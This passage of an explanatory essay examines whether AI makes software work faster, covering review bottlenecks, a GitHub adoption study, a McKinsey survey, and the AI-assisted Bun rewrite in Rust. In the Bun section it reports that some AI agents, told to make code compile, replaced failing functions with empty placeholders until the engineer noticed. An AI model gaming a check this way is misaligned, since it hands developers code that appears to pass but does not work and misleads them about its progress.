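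More thinking can sometimes replace waiting. Engineers can crash a simulated car overnight instead of building a real one for every test. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories measure them, and a single measurement can take months. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had already measured, and the accuracy of a crash simulation depends on the physics its programmers put in.

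Thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 recent changes broke a program, and each test takes an hour. A programmer who checked the changes in order would need about 500 hours on average. Testing the version halfway through would show which half contains the fault, and by repeatedly halving what is left, the programmer could find it in ten hours. This works because each result rules out many possibilities. Halving would not help with Hutter's combination lock, where a wrong guess rules out only that guess.

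Software-only projects should have the fewest outside delays, because they need no factory and many of their experiments run as fast as the computer does. If faster work leads to more useful results anywhere, it should do so in programming, where several research teams have measured the effects of AI.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure productivity by counting pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

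The 564 developers who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so they had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 46 percent by April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows as developers gain experience.

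Review became the slow part. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Under Amdahl's law, the slow part takes a fixed amount of time, but here the extra output made it slower. Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

The company kept up mainly by doing less human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes afterward, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, the share of changes undone would not reveal code that works today but becomes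 hard to maintain in three years.

The researchers did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers. They treat the result as an upper bound because the company had unusually favorable conditions, with no limits on spending for AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

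Other evidence on review is mixed. A study of 278,790 review conversations, summarized in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

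### From lines of code to releases

Merged code still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

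| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and publishing a finished version. Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. To explain the pattern, the economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more AI output is a poor substitute for that effort.

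Amdahl's law is a special case of the formula that Forethought applied to AI research, with ρ set to −1. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a ρ of −3, a tighter bottleneck. If AI output and human effort had equal weight at some stage, and human effort stayed the same, unlimited AI output would double the result under Amdahl's law but raise it by only 26 percent at a ρ of −3.

The researchers also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which.

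These figures could understate the benefit, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to and the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so even careful matching may miss differences between those who did and those who didn't. The study is still better evidence about usefulness than a count of pull requests, because it tracks work closer to the point where people use it.

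Company profits are a further step removed from faster work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their company was expanding its use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

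The flat figure is weak evidence that the agents bring no financial benefit. It counts how many respondents report any effect on profit, so it would not change if a company's gain grew from 1 percent to 10. It also covers companies of all sizes, while the use of agents grew only at large ones. Competition may lead companies to pass savings on to customers, and respondents gave their impressions rather than audited accounts.

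### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had grown tired of crashes and memory leaks, many of which came from managing memory by hand in Zig, the programming language Bun was written in. Another language, Rust, catches many memory mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust, and he could not justify freezing other work for that long.

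Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes completing the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewing copies saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. At standard prices, the computation would have cost about $165,000.

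Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner's agents finished the first full translation in about two days, but none of it worked. They then cleared about 16,000 Rust compiler errors and spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass.

Those tests are the main reason the fast work was useful. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version, and on one operating system they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the code when every test passed on all six platforms, without removing or skipping any. The new program was also meant to do what the old one did, so nobody had to ask users what they wanted.

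The agents could not have been trusted to judge their own success. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He noticed and changed the instructions. Even the tests missed 19 faults that the team later found and fixed. One occurred because Rust dropped a necessary step from the finished version of the program but kept it in the debugging version.

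Sumner's account is unusually detailed, but he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. The year of work he says he saved is his own estimate. The new version fixes 128 bugs and is 2 to 5 percent faster on his benchmarks, so the project produced improvements as well as a large amount of code.

Releasing the new version of Bun took longer than rewriting it. Anthropic began using the new version inside Claude Code in June, but on July 19 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the latest official release was still the May 12 version, written in Zig. By then 11 weeks had passed since Sumner started the rewrite, and doing it instantly would have saved only 11 days.

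### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Fortune (2026), citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that the company's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code it merges. The same post reports that Anthropic ships eight times as much code per engineer each quarter as it averaged from 2021 to 2025.

Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic develops better models. Suppose the engineers write code eight times as fast, and that writing code used to take half the time needed to develop a model. By Amdahl's law, development would be 1.8 times as fast. The pace would double only if writing code had taken at least 57 percent of the time. Training runs and experiments also take time, and they depend on how much compute the company has.

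Eight times as much code probably produces less than eight times as much finished work. In the GitHub study, developers wrote 17 times as many lines but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic's engineers may do better, since they know the tools well and get new models early.

The industry's highest score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen at a steady pace since September 2024, while AI went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. If eight times as much code had brought close to eight times as much progress, the index should have started to rise much faster. This is only a rough check, because progress might have slowed without AI's help, and improvements in coding may take time to affect new models.
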